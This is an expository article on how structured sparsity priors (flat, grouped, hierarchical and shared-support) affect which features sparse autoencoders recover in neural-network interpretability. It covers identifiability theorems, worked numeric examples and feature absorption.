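# How structured sparsity priors shape the features that interpretability methods recover

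## Sparse dictionaries and four ways to be sparse

Sparse dictionary learning methods describe each item in a dataset as a combination of a few building blocks from a large stock, which they learn from the data. Since about 2023, interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have used these methods to break a network's internal states into parts people can name. Unless strict mathematical conditions hold, the same data allow many such decompositions, so the methods need an assumption, called the sparsity prior, about which building blocks are likely to occur together. Researchers now use four alternative priors, all with long histories in statistics and signal processing, and these can recover different parts from the same network.

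### Concepts as directions

A neural network handles text in fragments called tokens and images in small square patches. For each token or patch, every layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation, which often has several thousand entries. A single entry, or neuron, is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) note in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. Most current work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the few directions whose concepts are present.

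Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, give the hypothesis a precise form. Let x be an activation with m entries. There must be p directions of length one such that

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ

where p is much larger than m, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and at most k of the numbers z₁, …, zₚ differ from zero, with k far below p. The directions are atoms and together form the dictionary. The numbers z₁, …, zₚ are the code of x, and the positions of the non-zero ones are its support. A concept is a factor that is present in the activations, while a feature is what a method learned in order to capture one. The two need not match.

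A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so p can exceed m only if the directions for some concepts overlap, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The overlap can be very small. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, relies on the cosine between two random directions shrinking in proportion to 1/√m. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical value is about 1/64. Each active concept then adds a little noise to the reading of every other, which is tolerable as long as few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed the effect of sparsity in small trained networks. When features were common, a network gave the most important ones their own perpendicular dimensions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it packed in more of them than it had dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

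Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, showing that a language model's activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours lie along curves and surfaces, which no single direction can describe.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the code z. Its decoder multiplies z by the dictionary and adds a bias, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to lower

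‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The sum on the right is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much error is traded for a sparser code. Training also has to limit the length of the atoms. Otherwise, doubling every atom and halving every code entry would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because it pushes an entry towards zero with constant force, however small the entry is. The push of a squared penalty fades near zero, so it leaves many tiny entries. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) gives the L1 solution for perpendicular atoms, with a factor of ½ on the error. Each entry is the inner product of x with its atom, moved towards zero by λ and set to zero if it would cross. At λ = 0.5, an inner product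 of 0.3 becomes 0, and an inner product of 2 becomes 1.5. The penalty therefore also shrinks the entries that stay nonzero, which is an unwanted side effect. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the others to zero. Liao and colleagues train TopK SAEs with 32 times as many features as the activation has entries, and let 256 be active for each token or patch.

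An SAE differs from older sparse coding in its encoder, which computes a code in one pass instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every input. Finding the best support of a given size is NP-hard for general dictionaries, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. The encoder sometimes returns a worse code than a slow search would find.

### Four priors and their formulas

If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise, minimising the error plus a penalty λR(z) finds the most probable code under a prior proportional to exp(−λR(z)), so codes with a larger R have lower prior probability. Mencattini and colleagues use this known result to show that a penalty summed over tokens treats the codes of different tokens as independent. The four priors differ in their choice of R.

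Flat sparsity uses either the L1 penalty Σⱼ |zⱼ| on each input or a limit k on the L0 count, the number of non-zero entries. Any k features may be active together, and the features active on one input don't affect which may be active on the next.

Grouped sparsity divides the features into blocks. Write z_g for the part of the code that belongs to block g. The penalty, known as the group lasso, is

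Σ_g ‖z_g‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ (the L2 norm) is ordinary Euclidean length. The sum acts on the lengths of blocks as L1 acts on single entries, so it removes whole blocks. Inside a block that survives, nothing drives individual entries to zero. This suits concepts with several dimensions, the use that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, make of it in their block-sparse featurizers.

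Hierarchical sparsity places the features in a tree. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, state the rule: a feature may be active only if all its ancestors are. Their penalty gives each feature j a group G(j) that contains j and everything below it, and sums the norms:

Σⱼ ‖z restricted to G(j)‖₂

The groups are nested, so a feature deep in the tree counts in its own group and in the group of every ancestor. If a feature two levels below the root is active alone at strength 1, the penalty is 3. Activating its parent at the same strength adds only 0.83, and then activating the root adds 0.32, whereas L1 would add 1 each time. In SAEs, the main reason to use such a prior is to reduce absorption, a failure in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

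Shared support concerns several inputs at once. Let zᵢⱼ be the strength of feature j on input i. The penalty is

Σⱼ √(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²)

This is called the row penalty because *Collaborative Hierarchical Sparse Modeling* (Sprechmann, Ramirez and colleagues, 2010) and other papers write each input's code as a column, which makes each feature a row. Once one input uses a feature, related inputs add less to the penalty by using that feature than by using a new one. The inner square root only combines a feature's strengths into one number and does not itself favour zeros, as *Simultaneously Sparse Solutions to Linear Inverse Problems with Multiple System Matrices* (2009) notes in passing.

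All four penalties are sums of norms over groups of entries. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) set out this formula for single codes in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*. Groups of one entry give L1, separate blocks give the group lasso, and nested groups give the tree penalty. The row penalty is also a group lasso, according to *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), with each group containing one feature's entries across all the inputs.

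Because these penalties are closely related, their names are used inconsistently. Liao and colleagues apply the row penalty to the patches of an image region and call it group sparsity. Sprechmann and colleagues use "hierarchical" for a group lasso with an added L1 term, which makes the entries inside each active block sparse too. In their example, each block represents a musical instrument. Several recordings of one duo share the same two blocks, but each melody uses different atoms within them.

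### The same eight entries in four patterns

This example has six features and four inputs, a to d. Every input uses two features at strength 1. The blocks pair feature 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. The tree, which Jenatton and colleagues use as an illustration, has feature 1 at the root, 2 and 3 below 1, 4 below 2, and 5 and 6 below 3. Each cell lists features 1 to 6 in order.

| Input | Scattered | Grouped | Hierarchical | Shared support |
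|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| b | 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| c | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| d | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The table below gives the penalties summed over the four inputs. Values can be compared only within a column, because each prior has its own λ.

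| Pattern | L1 penalty | Group lasso | Tree penalty | Row penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 8.00 | 8.00 | 17.66 | 6.83 |
| Grouped | 8.00 | 5.66 | 16.07 | 6.83 |
| Hierarchical | 8.00 | 8.00 | 9.66 | 4.83 |
| Shared support | 8.00 | 8.00 | 17.66 | 4.00 |

L1 gives every pattern the same score, and so would a limit of two features per input. Under a flat prior, the patterns can therefore differ only in how well they reconstruct the activations. Each structured penalty is lowest for the pattern it is designed to encourage. The row penalty is also low for the hierarchical pattern, because the root feature is active on all four inputs. General features tend to recur across inputs, so the hierarchical and row priors partly favour the same codes.

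Structure also reduces the number of possible patterns. Six features form 15 pairs, so if each of the four inputs can use any pair, there are 15⁴ = 50,625 patterns. Restricting each input to one block leaves 81, restricting it to a root with one child leaves 16, and requiring all inputs to share a single pair leaves 15. Silva, Chen and colleagues (2011) make the general argument for blocks in *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces*. In their example, sixteen atoms are divided into four blocks of four. An input that uses one block has 4 possible supports, compared with 1,820 if it could use any four atoms.

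A smaller search helps only if the concepts follow the pattern. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyses a pair of related inputs that represent one concept along two different directions. Two separate features reconstruct both inputs perfectly and incur a row penalty of 2λ. One common feature incurs a penalty of at most 1.41λ, but it leaves some reconstruction error unless the directions coincide. If the cosine between them is 0.8, the formula gives the common feature a total loss of 0.2 + 1.34λ, which is lower than 2λ once λ exceeds about 0.3. Above that value, the prior merges two directions that the network represents separately.

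### From image patches to language models

Signal processing researchers in the early 1990s used fixed dictionaries, above all wavelets, which are small wave patterns at many positions and scales. Wavelets form a tree from coarse to fine, and by 1993 image coders already used the rule that if a coefficient is zero, all its descendants are zero too. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead learned a dictionary from patches of natural images, requiring only that the codes be sparse. The learned atoms resembled the oriented, localised receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex. That same year Robert Tibshirani popularised the L1 penalty in statistics under the name lasso, though geophysicists had used it since the 1970s.

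The group penalty appeared in 1999, according to the 2014 survey by Mairal and colleagues, and Ming Yuan and Yi Lin's 2006 paper made it widely known. Zhao and colleagues introduced the tree penalty in 2009. A year later, Jenatton and colleagues used it to learn dictionaries, which they said had not been done before with this kind of penalty. They fixed the shape of the tree in advance and learned the contents of its nodes in training. The tree improved the reconstruction of image patches and produced a hierarchy of topics from text documents. Work on row penalties took place during the same period under names such as "simultaneous" and "collaborative" sparse coding.

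Interpretability researchers adopted the flat version of dictionary learning when they took up the method for language models in 2023. Fel and colleagues argue that the field should recover the rest of this older literature, which covers structured sparsity, defined by them as "sparsity with a prior over admissible supports".

### Three senses of "shared"

"Shared support" means support shared across inputs. In this sense, a feature is shared if it is active on many inputs and idiosyncratic if it is active on only a few. The row penalty promotes only this kind of sharing, and only among inputs that the researcher has grouped together.

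Researchers also ask whether a feature recurs across training runs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds often learn different dictionaries. One reason, according to Bhalla and colleagues, is that many sets of atoms can cover a concept equally well if it occupies a curve or surface. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which a support in one SAE must correspond to a single support in the other.

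Showing that two models share a feature is harder. Their activation spaces differ, often in size, so their dictionary atoms can't be compared directly. Researchers have to check whether two features fire on the same inputs, or train one dictionary on both models.

How often a feature fires doesn't determine whether it recurs across training runs. A feature for an obscure chemical could fire on only a handful of inputs and still appear in every run, while a feature that fires on every tenth token could appear from only one random initialization.

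## What the data can and cannot determine

When two training runs return different dictionaries, either at least one run stopped short of the best dictionary or the data allow more than one. Identifiability theory addresses the second possibility. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few atoms, perhaps with a little noise, and examines whether a different dictionary could reproduce the same activations with codes that obey the same prior. If one could, the data can't determine which dictionary is right, and more data of the same kind won't help.

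If researchers already know the dictionary, assuming structured sparsity makes it easier to work out which atoms are active. But if they have to learn the dictionary, as with an SAE, the same assumption can leave the directions of the atoms undetermined.

### Codes for a known dictionary

If the dictionary is known, whether an activation has only one sparse code depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. For example, the atoms d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (1, 1, −1) have spark 4, because any three are independent but d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄. Both sums equal (1, 1, 0), so that activation has two codes with two active atoms each, and no one can tell which is correct.

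Every code with at most k active atoms is unique exactly when the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k. If two different such codes produced the same activation, their difference would give a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms, which a spark above 2k rules out. In m dimensions the spark is at most m + 1, so guaranteeing uniqueness for all such codes requires at least 2k dimensions.

### Learning the dictionary as well

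A learned dictionary always leaves the order and scale of its atoms open, which is harmless. The question is whether anything else can change.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that any method that limits each code to k atoms and reproduces the data exactly must find the original dictionary, provided that the spark exceeds 2k and the data contain enough inputs from every possible support. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive a version of this result for SAEs from the more general principle that the remaining ambiguity consists of the changes of variables that turn permitted codes into permitted codes and keep the decoder within the permitted class. They add that the usual class of SAE models puts no lower limit on the spark and so lacks the guarantee.

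The requirement that every possible support appear in the data is very hard to meet, because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms with 40 active at a time has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. The requirement also conflicts with structured priors, which assume that most supports never occur.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that a much smaller family of supports can be enough. Let p be the number of atoms in the true dictionary and q the number in the learned one. Their theorem requires a family of supports, each with k atoms, that meets four conditions:

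- For every atom, the supports that contain it have only that atom in common. Garfinkle and Hillar call this the singleton intersection property.
- Every atom belongs to the same number of supports, r.
- The atoms in any two supports, taken together, are linearly independent.
- For each support, the data include more than (k − 1) × C(q, k) inputs that use it, where C(q, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from q. Their strengths must vary enough that any k of these codes are linearly independent.

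If a dictionary of the same size reproduces each input to within ε using at most k atoms, and ε is small enough, then each of its atoms matches a true atom, apart from order and scale, with an error at most proportional to ε.

### Nine atoms in a grid

The singleton intersection property does most of the work, and a grid shows how. Number nine atoms as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
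|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Let the supports be the three rows and three columns of a 3 × 3 grid of atoms, so that k = 3 and r = 2. Atom 5 is the only atom shared by the middle row {4, 5, 6} and the middle column {2, 5, 8}, and every other atom is likewise the only one shared by its row and column. If the atoms in any two supports are together linearly independent, which is possible in six dimensions, the data determine all nine directions using only 6 of the 84 possible supports.

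Suppose a rival dictionary of nine atoms also reproduces the data, and consider 169 inputs that use the middle row. The rival has 84 possible supports of three atoms, so at least three of these inputs must share one. Three independent inputs span the middle row's subspace, so the rival's three atoms span it too. Repeating the argument for every row and column gives six subspaces, each spanned by three of the rival's atoms.

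Each of these six subspaces contains three of the rival dictionary's nine atoms, which makes 18 memberships in total. No atom can lie in three subspaces, because any three include two rows or two columns, which meet only at zero. So each atom must lie in exactly two, a row and a column, which meet along the line of a single true atom. Two rival atoms can't lie on the same line, because the three rival atoms in a subspace containing that line would then span at most two dimensions. The rival dictionary is therefore the original one, reordered and rescaled.

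Without the columns, atom 5 occurs only in {4, 5, 6}, always together with atoms 4 and 6. The data still determine the three-dimensional subspace spanned by the middle row, but any three linearly independent directions in that subspace reproduce the data equally well, still with three active atoms per input. The same holds for the other two rows, so the data determine three subspaces but not the nine individual atoms.

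The theorem requires 1,014 inputs in the full grid, compared with 21,168 in the corresponding result by Hillar and Sommer. The number is still astronomical for a dictionary the size of an SAE's, because C(q, k) counts every support that a rival dictionary might use. But this is a worst-case figure, and in simulations with small families of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the chance of success approached one with a small fraction of that many inputs.

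Two extensions make the theorem more relevant to SAEs. The first covers learned dictionaries that are too large, which researchers may choose because they don't know how many atoms a network uses. If q(r − 1) is less than pr, the learned dictionary still contains at least p − (r − 1)(q − p) of the true atoms. In the grid, a learned dictionary of ten atoms must contain at least eight of the nine. The second extension shows that a dictionary can be recoverable even if it fails the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar arrange six atoms in a circle and let only neighbours occur together. Atom 6 equals the sum of atoms 1, 3 and 5, so the sum of atoms 1 and 3 also equals atom 6 minus atom 5. Atoms 1 and 3 are not neighbours, so only the code with atoms 5 and 6 can occur in the data.

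In *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) instead prove uniqueness by making an assumption about the strengths. If each active atom has strength +1 or −1 at random, and the dictionary is close enough to perpendicular on sparse codes, then every three atoms need to occur together in at least a small share of the inputs. The number of inputs required then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also construct a case in which every two atoms occur together but the dictionary is not identifiable. The grid fails the three-atom condition because atoms 1 and 5 never occur together. Their approach shows that information about strengths can sometimes replace variety in the supports. Neither helps with an atom that almost never appears, because too few inputs contain information about its direction.

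### Blocks determine subspaces but not axes

The rows-only grid is a small example of grouped sparsity, with three blocks and one block active per input. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, proved the general result for inputs that use up to s blocks of equal size. Write D_g for the atoms of block g in the true dictionary and D′ for a rival dictionary. If the rival can reproduce every combination of s blocks with s blocks of its own, then

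D_g = D′_π(g) M_g

where π reorders the blocks and M_g is an invertible matrix. The theorem also requires a block version of the restricted isometry property, which ensures that no two codes with s active blocks give the same activation. With blocks of one atom, M_g is a single number and the result reduces to the familiar ambiguity of order and scale. With larger blocks, M_g can rotate, stretch and mix the atoms, so the data identify the subspace of each block but not the axes inside it.

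The proof for one active block shows why the blocks stay intact. A rival dictionary must represent each atom of a true block with one of its own blocks. It must also represent the sum of two atoms from that true block with a single block, which is generally impossible if those atoms are in different blocks of the rival dictionary.

A block's total contribution to an activation, D_g z_g, has a definite meaning because it stays the same when M_g mixes the atoms and its inverse adjusts the code. The individual entries of z_g change under this mixing, so they have no definite meaning on their own. The group lasso cannot choose the axes, because rotating perpendicular atoms inside a block, and rotating their strengths to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the Euclidean length ‖z_g‖₂. Adding an L1 term inside the blocks, as Sprechmann and colleagues do, removes this symmetry, but only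 by assuming that the concept has sparse axes.

Grouping atoms into blocks has a clear advantage when the dictionary is known. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) gives the example of a code whose two active blocks contain 200 of its 298 entries, so it uses few blocks even though it is far from sparse entry by entry. The paper cites a result that a convex program finds the right blocks if (2k − 1)μ < 1, where k is the number of active blocks and μ is the largest cosine between two vectors from different blocks. With two active blocks, this condition requires μ to be below one third, however many atoms each block contains, provided that the atoms within a block are linearly independent. When a method has to learn the atoms, however, it can recover each plane or higher-dimensional subspace and still have no grounds for choosing particular axes within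 it.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer of this kind for a nonlinear model. Hidden variables produce observed ones through an unknown nonlinear function, and the structure lies in which hidden variables influence which observed ones. Suppose some hidden variables influence X₁ and X₂ but not X₃. Under mild conditions, the data are enough to separate these variables from all the others, but not necessarily from one another. In an SAE, the structure lies instead in which atoms are active on each input. In both settings, elements that always share the same role can be recovered only as a group.

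### A child that never appears without its parent

Hierarchies cause a more subtle problem. Let u be the direction of a parent concept, such as "animal", and c the direction of a child, such as "dog". Suppose that the parent sometimes appears without the child, but the child never appears without the parent. An input that contains both, at strengths a and b, satisfies

au + bc = (a − tb)u + b(c + tu)

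for any number t. The right-hand side uses a different child direction, c + tu, and corrects for the change by adjusting the parent's strength.

For example, let the parent direction be u = (1, 0) and the child direction be c = (0, 1). The activation (3, 2) equals 3u + 2c, but it also equals u + 2(1, 1) and 5u + 2(−1, 1), so the child direction could instead be (1, 1) or (−1, 1). All three decompositions reconstruct the activation exactly with only the parent and child atoms active. The same substitutions work for every input that contains the child, and they don't change the decomposition of inputs without it. The data therefore determine the plane spanned by parent and child, but not the child's direction within it.

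The parent's direction isn't ambiguous in this way, because some inputs contain the parent without the child. In Garfinkle and Hillar's terms, the supports that contain the parent can have only the parent in common, but every support that contains the child also contains the parent. A feature that fires on every input would create the same ambiguity for every other atom, because no atom would ever appear without it.

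Requiring non-negative strengths, as ReLU and standard TopK SAEs do, excludes any t that would make a − tb negative on some input. It still allows all negative values of t, and positive values up to the smallest ratio of a to b in the data.

Deeper trees leave more freedom in the features' directions. In the six-feature tree from Jenatton and colleagues, feature 5 lies below feature 3, which lies below feature 1. If every feature appears only with its ancestors, the direction of feature 5 could include any multiple of atoms 3 and 1. Features 4 and 6 also have two free multiples each, and features 2 and 3 have one each, for a total of eight. Supports alone therefore can't determine a child's direction under the strict rule that a child requires its parent.

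Extra assumptions about the strengths can decide between decompositions that fit the data equally well. If both strengths are +1 or −1 at random, as in the theorem by Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, changing the child's direction gives the parent strengths such as 1 − t and 1 + t, which violate the assumption. The main theorem of independent component analysis, as restated by Squires and Ravikumar, guarantees that a linear decomposition is unique apart from order and scale if the strengths are statistically independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are no more concepts than dimensions. But independence is hard to defend for a parent and child, since an input that is strongly about dogs is probably strongly about animals too.

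Without such assumptions, the penalty, not the data, determines the choice among dictionaries that fit equally well. For instance, a flat penalty favours child directions that already include some of the parent direction.

### What a shared support adds and what it costs

Assuming that related inputs share a support can resolve an ambiguity that a single input leaves open. In the earlier example of four atoms with spark 4, the activation (1, 1, 0) could be d₁ + d₂ or d₃ + d₄. If a second activation, (2, 1, 0), must use the same two atoms, the shared support can only be d₁ and d₂, because (2, 1, 0) equals 2d₁ + d₂ and no combination of d₃ and d₄ produces it. A second copy of (1, 1, 0) would have left both supports possible.

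The important quantity is the rank of the set, meaning the number of linearly independent codes in it. Davies and Eldar (2010), in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*, build on a bound by Chen and Huo. With a known dictionary and no noise, a set of inputs has a unique shared support of k atoms if

k < (spark − 1 + rank) / 2

Chen and Huo proved that this condition is sufficient. Davies and Eldar later proved that it is also necessary, in the sense that whenever it fails, some set of codes with that rank has a second solution.

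Suppose the spark is 41, the highest possible value in 40 dimensions. A single input has rank 1, so the bound allows at most 20 active atoms. A set of inputs with rank 20 allows up to 29, and a set with full rank, meaning as many independent codes as active atoms, allows up to 39. The limit is highest at full rank because the activations then span the entire subspace of the active atoms, so one can test whether each atom in the dictionary lies in that subspace. An inactive atom could pass only if it were a linear combination of the 39 active ones, and a spark of 41 rules that out.

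The bound applies only to exact data. Once there is noise, neighbouring image patches with almost proportional codes probably add little benefit. A method also benefits from the rank only if it uses it. Davies and Eldar show that common methods, including those that minimise mixed norms such as the row penalty, are "rank blind" in the worst case. Whatever the rank, some sets of inputs are almost as hard for these methods as the worst single inputs.

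When the dictionary is unknown, a shared support can also take information away. Suppose that every input in the dataset uses the same k atoms. Write D_S for these atoms and Z for their strengths across all inputs. Then for any invertible matrix M,

D_S Z = (D_S M)(M⁻¹ Z)

Both decompositions use k atoms and reproduce every activation. As in the rows-only grid, the data determine the subspace the atoms span but not which atoms span it. A full-rank set of inputs doesn't help, because it only establishes the subspace more firmly.

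To recover single atoms, researchers need many sets of related inputs, with supports that differ from set to set and overlap in the right way. They need fewer inputs if they know which ones belong together. In the grid, suppose a researcher knows which inputs use the same row or column and considers only rival dictionaries that preserve this grouping. Three independent inputs per set span its subspace, so the first step of the proof no longer requires 169 per set. Eighteen noiseless inputs are then enough to recover all nine atoms, compared with 1,014 when the grouping is unknown. The argument no longer applies if the grouping is wrong, for example if two patches in a set contain different concepts.

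### From dictionaries to sparse autoencoders

These theorems assume that a true dictionary generated the data. No one knows the true dictionary of a language model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines identifiability without it. An SAE is identifiable if two independent training runs, each with unlimited data, always give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the model's concepts but doesn't prove that the runs have recovered them.

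The definition includes the codes because a stable dictionary isn't enough to determine which features an SAE assigns to an input. The paper proves this with a dictionary that contains two perpendicular atoms and two more atoms in the same plane. For example, the atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1) and the unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the two perpendicular atoms, but it is also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Two SAEs could learn exactly these four atoms and still assign different features to every input in the plane.

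To exclude such cases, the paper requires that atoms used together be close to perpendicular. Take the supports of any two observed inputs and combine them. For every code z that uses only atoms from the combined set, the dictionary D must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. With perfectly perpendicular atoms of length one, δ is 0. This is a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property, which demands the same of all possible supports and is impractical to check for a large dictionary. The relaxed form plays the same role as the independence of any two supports in the theorem by Garfinkle and Hillar. Researchers can estimate how nearly a trained SAE meets it, though the result holds only for inputs like those used in training.

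A second requirement is that, for each atom, two of the observed supports have that atom and no other in common. This is stronger than the paper's summary of it, which rules out only two atoms that always occur together. A child that never appears without its parent violates the formal condition, even if the parent often appears without the child.

The SAE theorem's condition is also stricter than the singleton intersection property. Suppose there are four atoms and every set of three is a support. The three supports that contain atom 1 have only that atom in common, as Garfinkle and Hillar require. But any two of these supports share two atoms, so the theorem doesn't apply.

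The remaining requirements are that the codes on each support vary in all k directions and that the reconstruction error is small. The requirement on variation changed after the paper was accepted, when the researchers formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra and found that their original assumption was too weak. It guaranteed a varied batch of inputs with the same support in one SAE, but the proof also needs these inputs to share a support in the other SAE. The corrected version assumes that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume. Lean has checked the argument that matches the two dictionaries and codes, but the step from the volume assumption to the varied batch has only a conventional proof.

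Under these conditions, the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. But the theorem applies only when the error is very small. Let ζ measure how varied the codes on a support are. It can't exceed the length of the shortest code in the varied batch. With 40 active atoms and δ = 0, the most favourable value, the formula requires an error below about ζ/152 on every input. For activations of length one, this means a squared error well under 0.001, whereas the paper's SAEs trained on real activations have average errors of about 0.15 to 0.24. The theorem shows which properties favour agreement between runs, but it doesn't guarantee such agreement for any of these SAEs.

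### Sufficient conditions and actual training

Only the two results for known dictionaries, the spark condition and the joint-sparsity bound, state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. For learned dictionaries, Kong and Lucey, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, Garfinkle and Hillar, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* present their conditions only as sufficient, so an SAE that fails them may still have a unique dictionary. However, one of Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions, the singleton intersection property, is necessary if the strengths can take any value, because the substitution in the parent and child example works whenever one atom accompanies another in every support.

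Sufficient conditions can also be much stricter than necessary. For single atoms, the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 requires every cosine between atoms to be below 1/79 when 40 are active. A random dictionary in 4,096 dimensions fails this condition because its typical cosine is 1/64. Yet almost every dictionary of this dimension has a spark high enough for unique codes with up to 2,048 active atoms. The gap is partly due to robustness, since uniqueness based on spark can depend on exact data. Small cosines also allow an efficient method to find the code.

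Even a necessary and sufficient condition would not show that training finds the unique answer. Garfinkle and Hillar prove what a dictionary must look like if it closely reproduces every input with at most k atoms, but they do not show how to find one. Their results apply when the number of active atoms is strictly limited or their total number is minimised, and leave open whether a similar guarantee holds for the L1 penalty. An SAE's one-pass encoder may also miss the best set of active atoms, even with the right dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that optimisation is probably the main cause of the instability that remains in its own models, though they may also be too small.

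## The case for flat sparsity, and what it distorts

Training an SAE with a flat prior requires only a rough guess at how many concepts are active at once. A structured prior also requires a guess about how concepts relate, and a wrong guess can distort the features. Nobody knows all the concepts in a large language model, let alone how they relate, so it makes sense to start with a flat prior.

### What flat sparsity does well

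The method works on real models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, obtained features that automated scoring rated as more interpretable than the directions from other methods. SAEs can also scale to millions of features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).

Tests with planted features show when an SAE recovers the true features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, all independently. A plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four directions. SAEs can also tolerate some correlation between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 50 perpendicular features with randomly chosen correlations, and an SAE that used the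 correct average number of features per input learned all of them.

Relations between features can then be left to later analysis. A researcher can cluster the learned features and look for families among them, though the results so far are thin. In the discussion of *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, researchers who had looked at about 2,000 clusters from the language model Mistral-7B reported that only the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting. They said that flaws in their search method or the SAEs might explain this. Clustering also can only arrange the features that an SAE has learned. If training has altered a feature because of its relation to another, clustering starts from the altered version.

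### How absorption lowers the cost

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors for a parent concept and its child, such as "animal" and "dog", and suppose that the child never appears without the parent. The data then don't determine the child's direction, so the L1 penalty does. An input that contains both concepts at strength 1 is p + c. The true atoms, p and c, represent it with two entries of 1, for a penalty of 2. A single unit-length atom along p + c represents it with one entry of √2, for a lower penalty of about 1.41.

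Suppose that the parent is active on 10% of inputs and the child on 4%, which leaves 6% with the parent alone.

| | Atoms along p and c | Atoms along p and p + c |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost, parent alone | 1 | 1 |
| L1 cost, parent and child | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average number of active atoms | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Average L1 cost | 0.14 | 0.117 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second represents some inputs with one feature instead of two. An L1 penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, which also helps a TopK SAE by leaving one of the k places free for another feature.

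In the second dictionary, the parent feature does not fire when the child is present, so what looks like a feature for animals is really a feature for animals other than dogs. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption. The encoder produces the gap by subtraction. If it reads the parent with the vector p − c, the input p gives 1 and the input p + c gives 0.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily between the true dictionary and the absorbed one. They set the parent's encoder direction to p − δc and the child's atom to c + δp. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the average total activity falls steadily, from 0.14 to 0.10 in this example. The child's atom grows longer as δ rises, but with atoms held at length one the average still falls at every step, though only to 0.117. Training can therefore move from the true dictionary to the absorbed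 one without the loss ever rising. When they changed their four-feature experiment so that one of the rare features appeared only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed pair and left the two unrelated features intact.

Absorption can be partial when concepts vary in strength and have exceptions, as they do in real models. In one run, the parent's strength varied, and the parent feature still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

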